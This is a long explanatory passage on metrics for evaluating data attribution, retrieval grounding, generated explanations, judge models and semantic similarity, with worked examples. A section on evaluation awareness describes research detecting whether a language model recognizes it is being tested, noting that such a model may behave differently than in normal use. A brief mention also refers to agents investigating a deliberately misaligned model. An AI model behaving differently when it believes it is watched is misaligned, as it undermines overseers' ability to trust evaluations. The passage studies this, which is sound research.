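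This doesn't hold for every gradient method. On the Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK, Park and colleagues' method, had a tail-patch score of −0.02%. Its reciprocal rank was 0.401 with only about 300 wrong candidates per fact, but 0.001 on the full collection. On the training data, comparing gradients without scaling them gave a tail-patch score of only +0.04%, because long, irrelevant passages tend to have large gradients and rank near the top.

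Many of TrackStar's influential passages don't state the fact. Even for facts that appear between 100 and 1,000 times in the training data, only about 40% of its top ten passages supported the answer. For a question about one person's native language, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Other passages just repeated the answer many times. Some results were noise, such as the top passage for the fact that Cadillac was founded in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia. A good average score is weak evidence about any single passage.

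Because the tail-patch test favours gradient methods, retraining is a useful independent check. Park and colleagues ran one on the real-fact benchmark from Akyürek and colleagues, where TRAK had a reciprocal rank of 0.42 and BM25 had 0.77. They removed passages from the training set, trained the model again and measured how far its accuracy fell on 50 facts it had previously known:

| Passages removed | Fall in accuracy |
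|---|---|
| Those that TRAK ranked highest | 34% |
| Those that BM25 ranked highest | 10% |
| All those annotated as stating the fact | 12% |

The model still gave most of the answers after the removal of every passage it was supposed to have learned them from. Park and colleagues suggest that the model may combine facts, such as that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. They suggest it may also learn a pattern, for example from a passage saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian. Annotation errors could explain part of the result, but Park and colleagues think the differences are too large for that to be the main cause. The experiment undermines the assumption behind fact tracing that a model learns a fact from the passages that state it.

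Later results are mostly consistent with this. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies the tail-patch score to open-ended text, for which no list of correct passages exists, and checks the score by full retraining. Removing the passages chosen by its own gradient method hurt the model more than removing those chosen by BM25, Gecko or TrackStar. *LoRIF* (2026) reports that a judge model rates passages found by comparing the model's internal vectors as relevant, but that these passages have much lower tail-patch scores than those found by gradient methods.

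Vector comparison can still work if the vectors are trained for attribution. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025), a method that trains its vectors this way had the best linear datamodeling score on all four datasets, while earlier methods based on internal vectors had low scores.

### Altered and invented facts

A benchmark can remove the shared words that may explain BM25's success. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) replaced names in the supporting passages with related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft. BM25's first 50 results then contained 31% of the supporting passages for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 63% for the best gradient method.

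Jiao and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that attribution methods consistently beat the baselines. On the same model, one gradient method found only 23%, and a comparison of internal vectors, which they count as a baseline, nearly tied with the best. On a smaller model, Pythia-1B, BM25 had a slightly higher reciprocal rank than three of the five attribution methods.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, instead taught a model fictitious facts, such as the value that a newly named function always returns. The model could only have learned the answer from the documents that define the function. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced recall to nearly zero. BM25 still performed well because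 the function's name appears in both the query and the right documents.

Yu and colleagues trace the failure to two causes. Most methods average over every token in a document, though only a few tokens state the fact. The standard training loss also makes a token's gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. A token predicted with probability 0.99 therefore counts only a fiftieth as much as it would at 0.5, other things being equal. Once the model has learned a fact, it probably predicts the tokens that state it confidently.

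To remedy this, they compute gradients with a different loss, −log(p / (1 − p)), which removes this factor, and average only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document. In a test with 50 documents per fact and irrelevant look-alikes, the simplest gradient method had a recall of 0.01. The new loss alone raised it to 0.35, the token selection alone to 0.30, and both together to 1.00. The new loss also improved results by up to 4.9 times in retraining tests on real facts.

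A network can only have learned an invented fact from the documents that state it, but this doesn't show that each of those documents mattered. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing one would probably change little, yet all 50 are treated as correct when recall is calculated.

### Documents in the prompt

In retrieval-augmented generation, the evidence is in the prompt. Toolkits based on the Ragas framework, including *ragR* (2026), have a judge model score the retrieved passages and the answer. The usual metrics run from 0 to 1:

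- Context precision: the average precision of the retrieved list, counting only the relevant passages that the search returned. It is high when relevant passages come before irrelevant ones.
- Context recall: the share of the claims in a reference answer that the retrieved passages support.
- Context relevance, from the original paper by Es and colleagues: the share of sentences in the retrieved text that are needed to answer the question.
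- Groundedness: the share of the generated answer's claims that the passages support.

Together, these metrics can distinguish a poor search from an answer that goes beyond its sources. Small choices in the procedure affect the scores. For example, the groundedness metric in *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) checks each claim against one document at a time, so a claim that needs two documents can count as unsupported.

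None of the four metrics measures whether the model used the documents. Suppose an experimenter asks a model about the Eiffel Tower, and the search returns one document. The answer makes five claims: the tower is in Paris, Gustave Eiffel's company built it, it was built for a world's fair, it was finished in 1889, and it is 330 metres tall. The document supports the first four and doesn't mention the height, so groundedness is 4/5 = 0.8. If the reference answer contains just those four claims, context recall is 1. The experimenter then deletes the document and asks again, and the model gives the same answer word for word. The document had no measured effect on the answer, and the model probably knew the facts from training.

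The deletion does not prove that the model did not use the document. The document may have made the answer more probable without changing its wording, which comparing the answer's probability with and without the document would detect. The model might also have followed the document if it had contradicted what the model learned in training. Changing the date in the document to 1899 would test this. If the model then answers 1899, it takes the date from the document when the document gives one, even though it can answer without it.

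Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, make the same distinction for citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the model relied on the document. They call it "post-rationalization" when a model answers from prior beliefs and then cites a document that happens to agree. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, though this maximum may not be typical. Checking only whether citations were correct could not have detected this problem.

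## Word overlap, fluency and judge scores for generated text

A pipeline that generates a description produces no ranked list, so researchers usually score the text by counting the words it shares with a reference or by having a judge model grade it. Some also report perplexity, a measure of fluency. The review *Multimodal Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports that the word-overlap metrics BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and CIDEr are widely used wherever a reference explanation exists.

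### BLEU and ROUGE

Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations. It measures how much of a candidate text also appears in a reference. It counts n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words, and the calculation has three steps:

1. For each n from 1 to 4, count the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and divide by the number of n-grams in the candidate. The result is the precision pₙ. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Because of this clipping, "pets pets pets" has a precision of 1/3, not 3/3, against a reference that contains "pets" once.
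2. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions, which is the fourth root of their product.
3. Multiply by a brevity penalty BP, so that a system can't gain precision by writing very little. If the candidate has c words and the reference r, BP is 1 when c is larger than r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise.

BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

BLEU-1 and BLEU-2 stop at single words and at pairs. Many papers multiply the score by 100.

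ROUGE, which Lin introduced in 2004 for summaries, originally measured recall. ROUGE-N is the number of matching n-grams divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If its length is L, precision is L/c and recall is L/r. Most papers report F1, the harmonic mean of the two:

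ROUGE-L F1 = 2L / (c + r)

### The pet unit's descriptions scored

The reference for the pet unit, "pictures of pets such as dogs and cats", has eight words. Candidate B, "pictures of primates such as monkeys and apes", also has eight words and shares five with the reference in the same order ("pictures of", "such as" and "and"). Its ROUGE-L F1 is 2 · 5 / (8 + 8) = 0.63. Candidate A, "images of domestic animals kept as companions", has seven words and shares only "of" and "as", so its score is 2 · 2 / (7 + 8) = 0.27.

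| Candidate | Accuracy | ROUGE-L F1 | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: domestic animals kept as companions | Right | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| B: primates such as monkeys and apes | Wrong | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0 |
| C: animals | Too broad | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0 |
| D: dogs | Too narrow | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0 |

The only correct description has the lowest ROUGE-L score, and the one that names the wrong animals has the highest. B scores well because it copies the generic wording of the reference sentence, which gives no information about the unit.

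Four-gram BLEU is zero for every candidate. B matches five of its eight words and two of its seven pairs, but none of its six triples or five four-word runs, and a single zero precision makes the geometric mean zero. C and D have only three words each, so they contain no four-word runs and p₄ is 0/0. Implementations commonly treat this as zero, so even a one-word description identical to a one-word reference would score 0.

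BLEU was designed to score whole test collections. It adds up the n-gram counts over many sentences before dividing, so precisions of zero are rare. For single sentences, software can smooth the counts. Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of p₂, p₃ and p₄ gives scores of 0.27 for B, 0.17 for A, 0.14 for D and 0.13 for C. These scores depend heavily on length. Every word of D occurs in the reference, but D has only three words, so its brevity penalty of e^(1 − 8/3) = 0.19 reduces its score by about four fifths.

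Another remedy is BLEU-1, which counts only single words. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (Rahimi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) uses it to score explanations such as "impacts on medicare tax", which tell a user which aspect of a search a document covers. BLEU-1 avoids the zeros, but it ignores word order and still ranks B first.

### METEOR and CIDEr

METEOR, published by Banerjee and Lavie in 2005, also matches words with the same stem and words that a dictionary lists as synonyms. If m words match, precision P is m/c and recall R is m/r. The metric then groups the matches into chunks, which are runs of matching words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. With k chunks, the original formula is:

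METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) · (1 − 0.5 · (k/m)³)

The first factor is an average that gives recall nine times the weight of precision, and the second lowers the score when the matches are scattered. If the dictionary lists "images" as a synonym of "pictures", A has three matches in two chunks and scores 0.32, while B has five matches in three chunks and scores 0.56. D scores 0.34 and C scores 0.25, so the synonyms raise A above C but not above D or B. The dictionary can't match "domestic animals kept as companions" to "pets", because it compares only single words.

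CIDEr, which Vedantam and colleagues introduced for image captions in 2015, gives more weight to rare n-grams. It counts the n-grams in each text and multiplies each count by a weight that is larger when fewer items in the collection have that n-gram in their references. It then compares the two lists of weighted counts by cosine similarity and averages the results for n from 1 to 4.

Suppose a project has references for 1,000 units, and "pictures" occurs in 900 of them and "pets" in 5. The weight of "pictures" is ln(1000/900) = 0.11 and that of "pets" is ln(1000/5) = 5.3, about 50 times as much. This weighting would remove most of B's undeserved credit, but it wouldn't help A, which shares only "of" and "as" with the reference. D would probably come first because it contains "dogs".

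### Perplexity

Perplexity needs no reference. It measures how well a language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it:

PPL = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the language model gives to token i, and N is the number of tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the perplexity is 2.8, roughly what it would be if each token were one of three equally likely options. Lower values mean more predictable text.

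Perplexity depends only on the text and the language model, not on the network that the text is supposed to explain. "Pictures of primates such as monkeys and apes" is ordinary English, so it probably scores about as well as the reference, even though the unit responds to pets. Neither perplexity would change if the unit responded to primates instead.

Perplexity is an unreliable measure of writing quality. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, point out that it depends on text length and that repetition can lower it. They found that tautological text with no explanatory content can match or beat real explanations on metrics that use only token probabilities or word frequencies.

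They propose seven other metrics for how well an explanation reads as a connected account. One shuffles the sentences and measures the relative rise in perplexity. If perplexity rises from 20 to 25, the score is 0.25. A list of separate facts should score lower, because its order matters less. In their example, a list and a narrative report the same five influences on a credit decision, but only the narrative connects them. These metrics are better suited to comparing writing styles, but a narrative that named the wrong influence as the strongest could score as well as a correct one.

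Explanations can also become less fluent as they become more informative. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained verbalizers by rewarding text from which a second model could rebuild the activation. During training, the writing got steadily worse while the explanations became more informative on tests with known answers. Choosing a version by the quality of its prose would have favoured the less informative ones.

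### Agreement with human ratings of explanations

Early studies tested these metrics by comparing them with human judgements. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) collected human explanations for a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One of these explanations is that a person holding a stick cannot be "empty-handed", because holding it involves using one's hands.

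They trained three models to write such explanations and computed BLEU against two human explanations per example. They also scored a third human explanation against the same two. Then they graded the first 100 test examples by hand, giving partial credit for incomplete explanations, and counted only examples where the model had chosen the right label.

| Writer | BLEU | Explanations judged correct |
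|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts the label, then explains it | 22.40 | 35% |
| Model that explains first | 24.14 | 50% |
| Model that explains first, with an attention mechanism | 27.58 | 64% |
| People | 22.51 | about 90% |

The figure for people comes from a separate check of 1,000 human explanations. BLEU ranks the three models correctly, but the weakest model scores level with people and the other two score higher. Camburu and colleagues concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task and used human grades instead.

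A small error can make an explanation wrong but leave its BLEU score high. In one reported case, a generated explanation of 20 words was one word away from being correct. A candidate that differs from a 20-word reference in a single word near the middle still has a BLEU of 0.86.

Conversely, correct explanations can have little in common. *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021) gives the example of the question "Is the girl happy?" with the answer "yes". One correct explanation points to the girl's big smile, and another to the goal that her team has just scored. As worded in the paper, the two explanations have nine and seven words and share only two in the same order, so the ROUGE-L F1 between them is only 0.25.

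Kayser and colleagues collected ratings for 3,566 explanations by four models that answer questions about images or check statements about them. Up to three people rated whether each explanation justified the answer, choosing yes, weak yes, weak no or no. The table gives the Spearman rank correlation between each metric and the average rating.

| Metric | All data | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
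| BLEU-4 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| CIDEr | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| METEOR | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

BERTScore compares words by their vectors in a language model. Even its correlation of 0.29 accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the ranks. The metrics worked best on VQA-X, where many explanations are simple, and worst on VCR, where the task requires speculation about film scenes and so allows many different good explanations. On VCR, the correlations for BLEU, ROUGE-L and CIDEr were not statistically significant.

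*A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) tested metrics on crowd-sourced explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of several events depend on one another. BERTScore and BLEURT, a metric trained to predict human ratings, correlated better with people's ratings than BLEU and ROUGE did. In the image study, however, BLEURT's correlation was only 0.25, lower than METEOR's.

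How well these metrics agree with human ratings also depends on what people rate. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with votes on grammar but clearly disagreed with votes on whether an explanation was sufficient and concise. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), a paper on implicit hate speech, BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L tracked ratings of informativeness more closely than ratings of clarity.

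Some reference explanations are too poor for a comparison with them to mean much. *WT5?!* (2020) quotes a question from a question-answering dataset that asks what people fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer", and the reference explanation is "health complications". A model that explained the answer properly would score close to zero against this reference.

Word overlap seems more useful for ranking similar systems on one task than for deciding whether a given explanation is right. Rahimi and colleagues found that their system beat the baselines on BLEU-1 and ROUGE, and in 73% of samples most raters preferred its text to the strongest baseline's.

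Even a metric that correlated perfectly with the ratings in the image study would measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the raters saw the image, the question and the explanation, but nothing about how the model had reached its answer. For one of the four models, the names of objects in the image were the only visual information used to generate explanations. Its explanations still scored higher on average than those of two models that used detailed image features. Kayser and colleagues attribute this to the ability of its language model, GPT-2, to write convincing text, and leave faithfulness to future work.

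### Recent use of text comparison

Researchers still evaluate explanations by comparing texts. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector of AI-generated images and a separate language model that explains the detector's verdicts. The paper evaluates these explanations with ROUGE-L and two measures of semantic similarity. They scored 27.5 out of 100 on ROUGE-L on one test set and 20.1 on another, the best of the systems compared on both.

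The references describe visible flaws, such as a horse with a neon-blue tail. An explanation that matches the reference correctly reports the flaw, but the detector may have classified the image based on something else, such as a faint texture across the whole image. Giakoumoglou and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reconstruct the detector's internal reasoning.

The language model receives the image, the verdict and guidance vectors computed from the detector's internal features. In one experiment, the guidance vectors came from other images instead, and BERTScore fell from 72.1 to 68.9, so the right guidance improves the text. But the explanations kept 96% of their score with the wrong guidance, which suggests that most of the score comes from the image, the verdict and the style the model learned in training.

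In *Rank, Don't Generate*, Kabongo, Satouf and Guigue (2026) evaluate explanations of product recommendations by having a system rank short statements from customer reviews, which avoids scoring whole paragraphs. Each statement must give one opinion about one aspect of the product. "The product is fun and easy to use" breaks this rule because it combines two opinions, and would be half right if the product were fun but difficult. They also merge paraphrases such as "fun" and "enjoyable" so that a system can't earn credit twice for the same idea. The rankings can then be scored with the usual ranking metrics.

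This makes errors easier to locate, but the answer key has the same limitation as any other reference. Its statements come from the user's own review, so they show what mattered to the user, not why the system recommended the product. When systems had to rank only the statements about the recommended product, a simple baseline based on the statements' popularity in the user's history did at least as well as the best published model.

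Other researchers add human ratings. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 12 people ranked 120 explanations of fact-checking decisions by helpfulness, coverage, lack of redundancy, consistency and overall quality. These criteria cover more than word overlap does, but they still measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### Judge models

A judge model replaces the human rater, and the experimenter decides what evidence it receives along with the text. Judges can accept paraphrases that word counts miss. Given the reference for the pet unit, a capable judge would probably accept A and reject B.

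The simplest procedure is to have the judge grade one text at a time, as Templeton and colleagues did with their scale from 0 to 3. Grades from different experiments are comparable only if the judge, the instructions and the evidence are the same.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts and picks the better one. This avoids defining a scale, but one text wins even when both are wrong. If the choice is between B and C, a good judge should pick "pictures of animals", although that description is too broad. A method's win rate therefore depends on which method it is compared with.

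The judge can also split a text into claims and check each one. "Dogs and cats, usually indoors" contains three claims about the pet unit, and the third might be false while the others are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to extract claims about the input from each explanation and check them against the input text. They report that this judge was generally reliable but sometimes put claims in the wrong category.

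The evidence a judge receives matters more than the judging procedure. A judge given only the reference "pictures of dogs" for the pet unit would accept D. A judge given new images and the unit's activations might notice that the cat also activates the unit. Simulators extend this idea by predicting activations from a description.

### Biases of judge models

Kabongo and colleagues object that judge models depend heavily on the prompt and can be biased, and that many are proprietary, which makes results hard to reproduce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revised their instructions when they had Claude Opus 4.6 grade reports by AI agents that investigated a deliberately misaligned model. An earlier version gave too little credit to reports whose evidence came from the model's activations instead of its training data, so they added a clause. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted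 the instructions until the judge matched their grades, so the match is not an independent estimate of the judge's accuracy.

A judge's verdict may also depend on features unrelated to quality, such as the order of the texts, their length, or their resemblance to the judge's own writing. In pairwise comparisons, an experimenter can measure the effect of order by running each comparison twice, swapping the texts the second time.

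Suppose a judge compares methods X and Y on 100 units in both orders. It prefers X both times for 35 units and Y both times for another 35. For 24 units it picks whichever description comes first, and for the other 6 whichever comes second. With X always first, X would win 35 + 24 = 59 comparisons. With X always second, it would win 35 + 6 = 41. The judge consistently prefers each method equally often, but an experiment that used only one order would make the method shown first look clearly better.

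To test for a length bias, an experimenter can pad a description without changing its claim, for example by turning "pictures of dogs" into "pictures in which one or more dogs can be seen". If the grade rises, the judge is biased towards length. A bias towards the judge's own style is harder to isolate, because a model may write well and also score its own writing too highly. Comparing its grades with those from people or from another developer's model can help. This comparison would be useful for the investigation reports, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 powered the agents and a model from the same family graded them.

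### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually validate a judge by having people grade a sample of the same texts. The share of identical grades is easy to understand, but it can be high by chance when one grade is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater assigned grades at random but kept their own grade frequencies. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level.

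Suppose a person and a judge model grade 100 descriptions:

| | Judge: good | Judge: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Person: good | 85 | 5 |
| Person: bad | 5 | 5 |

The judge and the person agree on 90 of the 100 descriptions. Both call 90% of them good, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. The judge identified only five of the ten descriptions the person called bad, which is a serious weakness if its purpose is to find bad descriptions. If each rater had called half of the descriptions good, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

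### A judge for evaluation awareness

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a judge to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, recognized when it was being tested. A model that recognizes a test may behave differently than in normal use. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a verbalizer explain the activation at each one. The judge then decided whether each explanation showed evaluation awareness. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if the judge flagged at least one of its 50 explanations.

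The difficult part was separating explanations that refer to a test from those that only describe a task's format or subject. For a chemistry question from GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the judge flagged an explanation that mentioned a "GPQA-style question" but not one that mentioned an Indian chemistry exam, because students take such exams too.

Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the judge on 97% of them, which is all but about six. With a sample of this size, the true rate is probably between 93% and 99%. This is good evidence that the judge applies their definition much as they would, which let them use it on far more explanations than people could read.

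The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the 186 explanations showed awareness. If the researchers and the judge each flagged half of them, 97% agreement gives a kappa of 0.94. If each flagged 5%, kappa is 0.68, and if each flagged 2%, kappa is 0.23. At 2%, a judge that never flagged anything would have agreed with the researchers 98% of the time.

On 50 transcripts of ordinary use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the judge flagged only two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. This is better evidence of a low false-alarm rate than the 97% is, because small error rates add up over the 50 explanations for each transcript. If the judge wrongly flagged 3% of harmless explanations, independently of one another, it would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78% of harmless transcripts, which these results rule out.

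The choice of 50 tokens also affects the result, since adding more tokens can only raise the number of flagged transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the rule arbitrary and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. They recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations or conditions.

Their definition is also debatable. It counts noticing that a question resembles one from GPQA, which is not quite the same as believing that someone is running a test, and another researcher might exclude it. The hand check couldn't settle this because the researchers and the judge used the same definition.

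The agreement between the researchers and the judge also did not test whether the explanations were accurate. If the verbalizer invented a reference to a safety test, both would correctly mark the text as aware, even though the reference was false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the model's true belief cannot be observed, so they changed the prompts and the model's activations in ways that should make it more or less suspicious, then checked whether the measure changed as expected.

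## Semantic similarity between descriptions

Semantic similarity metrics are meant to compare meanings instead of words. Most use an encoder, a network that turns text into vectors, on the assumption that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. For the pet unit, a good encoder should place candidate A, "images of domestic animals kept as companions", close to the reference.

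### Cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching coordinates, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (12 + 12) / (5 · 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (6, 8), it is 1, because the two vectors differ only in length.

A sentence encoder turns each description into a single vector, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is used to measure how similar the descriptions are. The cosine can range from −1 to 1, but *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a paper on automatic grading, notes that values for text usually fall between 0 and 1. It also states that cosine similarity works as a measure of meaning only if the encoder's training took cosine similarity into account.

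### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric that compares texts token by token. An encoder such as BERT gives each token a vector that depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" has different vectors in texts about rivers and about loans. The metric computes the cosine similarity between the vectors of every candidate token and every reference token.

Take the candidate "dog pictures" and the reference "dogs photographed indoors", with invented similarities and one token per word:

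| | dogs | photographed | indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| pictures | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

- Precision is the average of the best match for each candidate token: (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85.
- Recall is the average of the best match for each reference token: (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.73.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.79.

The matching is greedy, which means each token takes its best match even if another token has already matched it. Here "photographed" and "indoors" both match "pictures". Recall is lower than precision because the candidate leaves out the location.

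Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight. If "indoors" had four times the weight of the other two reference words, recall would fall to (0.9 + 0.8 + 4 · 0.5) / 6 = 0.62.

An F1 of 0.79 looks high, but unrelated sentences can score almost as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute a baseline b, the average score of a million pairs of random sentences, and rescale the result:

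rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

With a baseline of 0.70, the example has a rescaled score of (0.787 − 0.70) / 0.30 = 0.29, but it would be 0.65 with a baseline of 0.40. The raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the baseline, which differs between encoders and languages. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the candidates.

Even after rescaling, a score of 1 is an unrealistic target. *Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI* (Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein, 2021) measured how similar people's captions of the same photograph were. In a standard collection of everyday scenes, the rescaled score between two people's captions averaged 0.35. Captions from a model called OSCAR averaged 0.42 against the human captions, so they were closer to the human captions than those were to one another. This doesn't show that OSCAR's captions were better, because it had been trained to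 write captions and may have learned the most typical wording.

On film scenes with complex social behaviour, OSCAR's score fell to 0.21, while agreement between people was almost the same, at 0.36. Since people still agreed about as much, the drop can't be explained by everyone describing these scenes in more varied ways.

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore mainly on machine translation. For translations into English from seven languages, they correlated each system's average score with human judgements. BERTScore's F1 had a higher correlation than BLEU for six of the languages, usually about 0.99. For Turkish, BERTScore's correlation was 0.50 and BLEU's was 0.66, but that comparison included only five systems. Averaging over a whole system cancels many errors on individual sentences, so these correlations are little evidence of how well BERTScore rates single texts. For single explanations,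 Kayser and colleagues found that it agreed only weakly with human ratings.

### BLEURT and two-way entailment

A learned metric is a model trained to predict a quality score from a candidate and a reference. *BLEURT* (2020) presents one based on BERT. According to *Evaluation of Question Answering Systems* (2022), its training has three steps:

1. BERT learns from ordinary text in the usual way.
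2. The model trains on Wikipedia sentences paired with altered versions. A program makes these by dropping words, by having BERT fill in blanks, or by translating a sentence into another language and back. The model learns to predict several existing scores for each pair, including BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, and whether one sentence follows from the other.
3. The model trains further on data from the task it will score, such as human ratings of translations.

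The last step lets BLEURT learn which differences matter to raters, which a fixed formula can't do. It also makes the metric depend on the kinds of text that people rated. Zhang and colleagues warn that learned metrics may generalize poorly to new domains, and a phrase about what activates a neuron differs greatly from a translated news sentence. *BLEURT* presents robustness to such changes as a design goal, but researchers who use the metric to score unit descriptions should still check it against human ratings of those descriptions.

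Entailment matching asks a stricter question than similarity. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. In two-way matching, a classifier tests both directions, and two descriptions count as equivalent only if each entails the other. To apply this to the pet unit, an experimenter can turn each description into a sentence of the form "The image shows …":

| Candidate | Candidate entails "a pet" | "A pet" entails candidate | Verdict |
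|---|---|---|---|
| A: a domestic animal kept as a companion | Yes | Yes | Equivalent |
| B: a primate | No | No | Different |
| C: an animal | No | Yes | Too broad |
| D: a dog | Yes | No | Too narrow |

Unlike a similarity score, this test shows the direction of the error. The table is idealized, since a strict classifier might not count a stray dog as a pet. The direction of entailment also depends on how the sentences are worded. "The unit responds to every animal" entails "the unit responds to every pet", the reverse of the direction in the table. An experimenter who mixed the two forms would confuse descriptions that are too broad with those that are too narrow.

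Some classifiers return probabilities. If the two directions have probabilities of 0.97 and 0.08, the average is 0.53, which looks like partial success. The lower value, 0.08, better reflects the requirement that both directions hold.

### The same labels scored by two encoders

An early evaluation of unit labels shows how much the choice of encoder matters. Oikarinen and Weng compared labels for the output units of an ImageNet classifier with the true class names. They computed the average cosine similarity with two encoders, CLIP's text encoder and a sentence encoder called mpnet:

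| Labelling method | CLIP | mpnet |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| MILAN | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| CLIP-Dissect, 20,000 common words | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| CLIP-Dissect, ImageNet class names | 0.99 | 0.97 |

Each row uses the same labels in both columns. CLIP-Dissect scores higher than Network Dissection in both, but its mpnet score (0.53) is lower than Network Dissection's CLIP score (0.69). Comparing those two scores would wrongly suggest that Network Dissection is better.

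Converting one scale to the other wouldn't fully solve this, because the two encoders also rank the methods differently. MILAN scores slightly higher than Network Dissection with CLIP and slightly lower with mpnet. A small lead with one encoder is therefore weak evidence that a method is better. CLIP-Dissect's lead is more convincing because it appears with both encoders.

### Whether cosine similarity measures meaning

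Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that in some models the cosine similarity between learned vectors is arbitrary, even when the model's predictions are not.

Their proof concerns matrix factorization, a linear method that recommender systems use. The model learns a vector for every user and every item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. For example, if two items have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) and a user has the vector (2, 1), the predictions are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. The cosine similarity between the items is 0.

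Dividing the second coordinate of every item by 10 and multiplying the second coordinate of every user by 10 changes the items to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and the user to (2, 10). The predictions are still 3 and 1, but the cosine similarity between the items is now 0.98. Rescaling the first coordinate instead makes it −0.98. The two items can therefore appear unrelated, nearly identical or nearly opposite without any change in the model's predictions.

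If training penalizes large numbers only in the product of the user and item matrices, all these versions are equally good, and the cosine is arbitrary. If it penalizes them in each matrix separately, training settles on one version and the cosine has a unique value. Steck and colleagues leave open whether that value is the best measure of similarity in meaning.

They also simulated purchases of 1,000 items in five known groups. Different rescalings of one trained model gave very different patterns of similarity between items. They used simulated data because they knew of no good metric for semantic similarity in real data.

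The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, because different layers often have different penalties, but they did not test this. One remedy they suggest is to train the model directly on cosine similarity. Many sentence encoders are already trained this way. Rescaling one coordinate of such an encoder would change its training loss, so the argument is much weaker for them. It is stronger for BERTScore, which takes cosines of vectors from models trained mainly to predict missing words.

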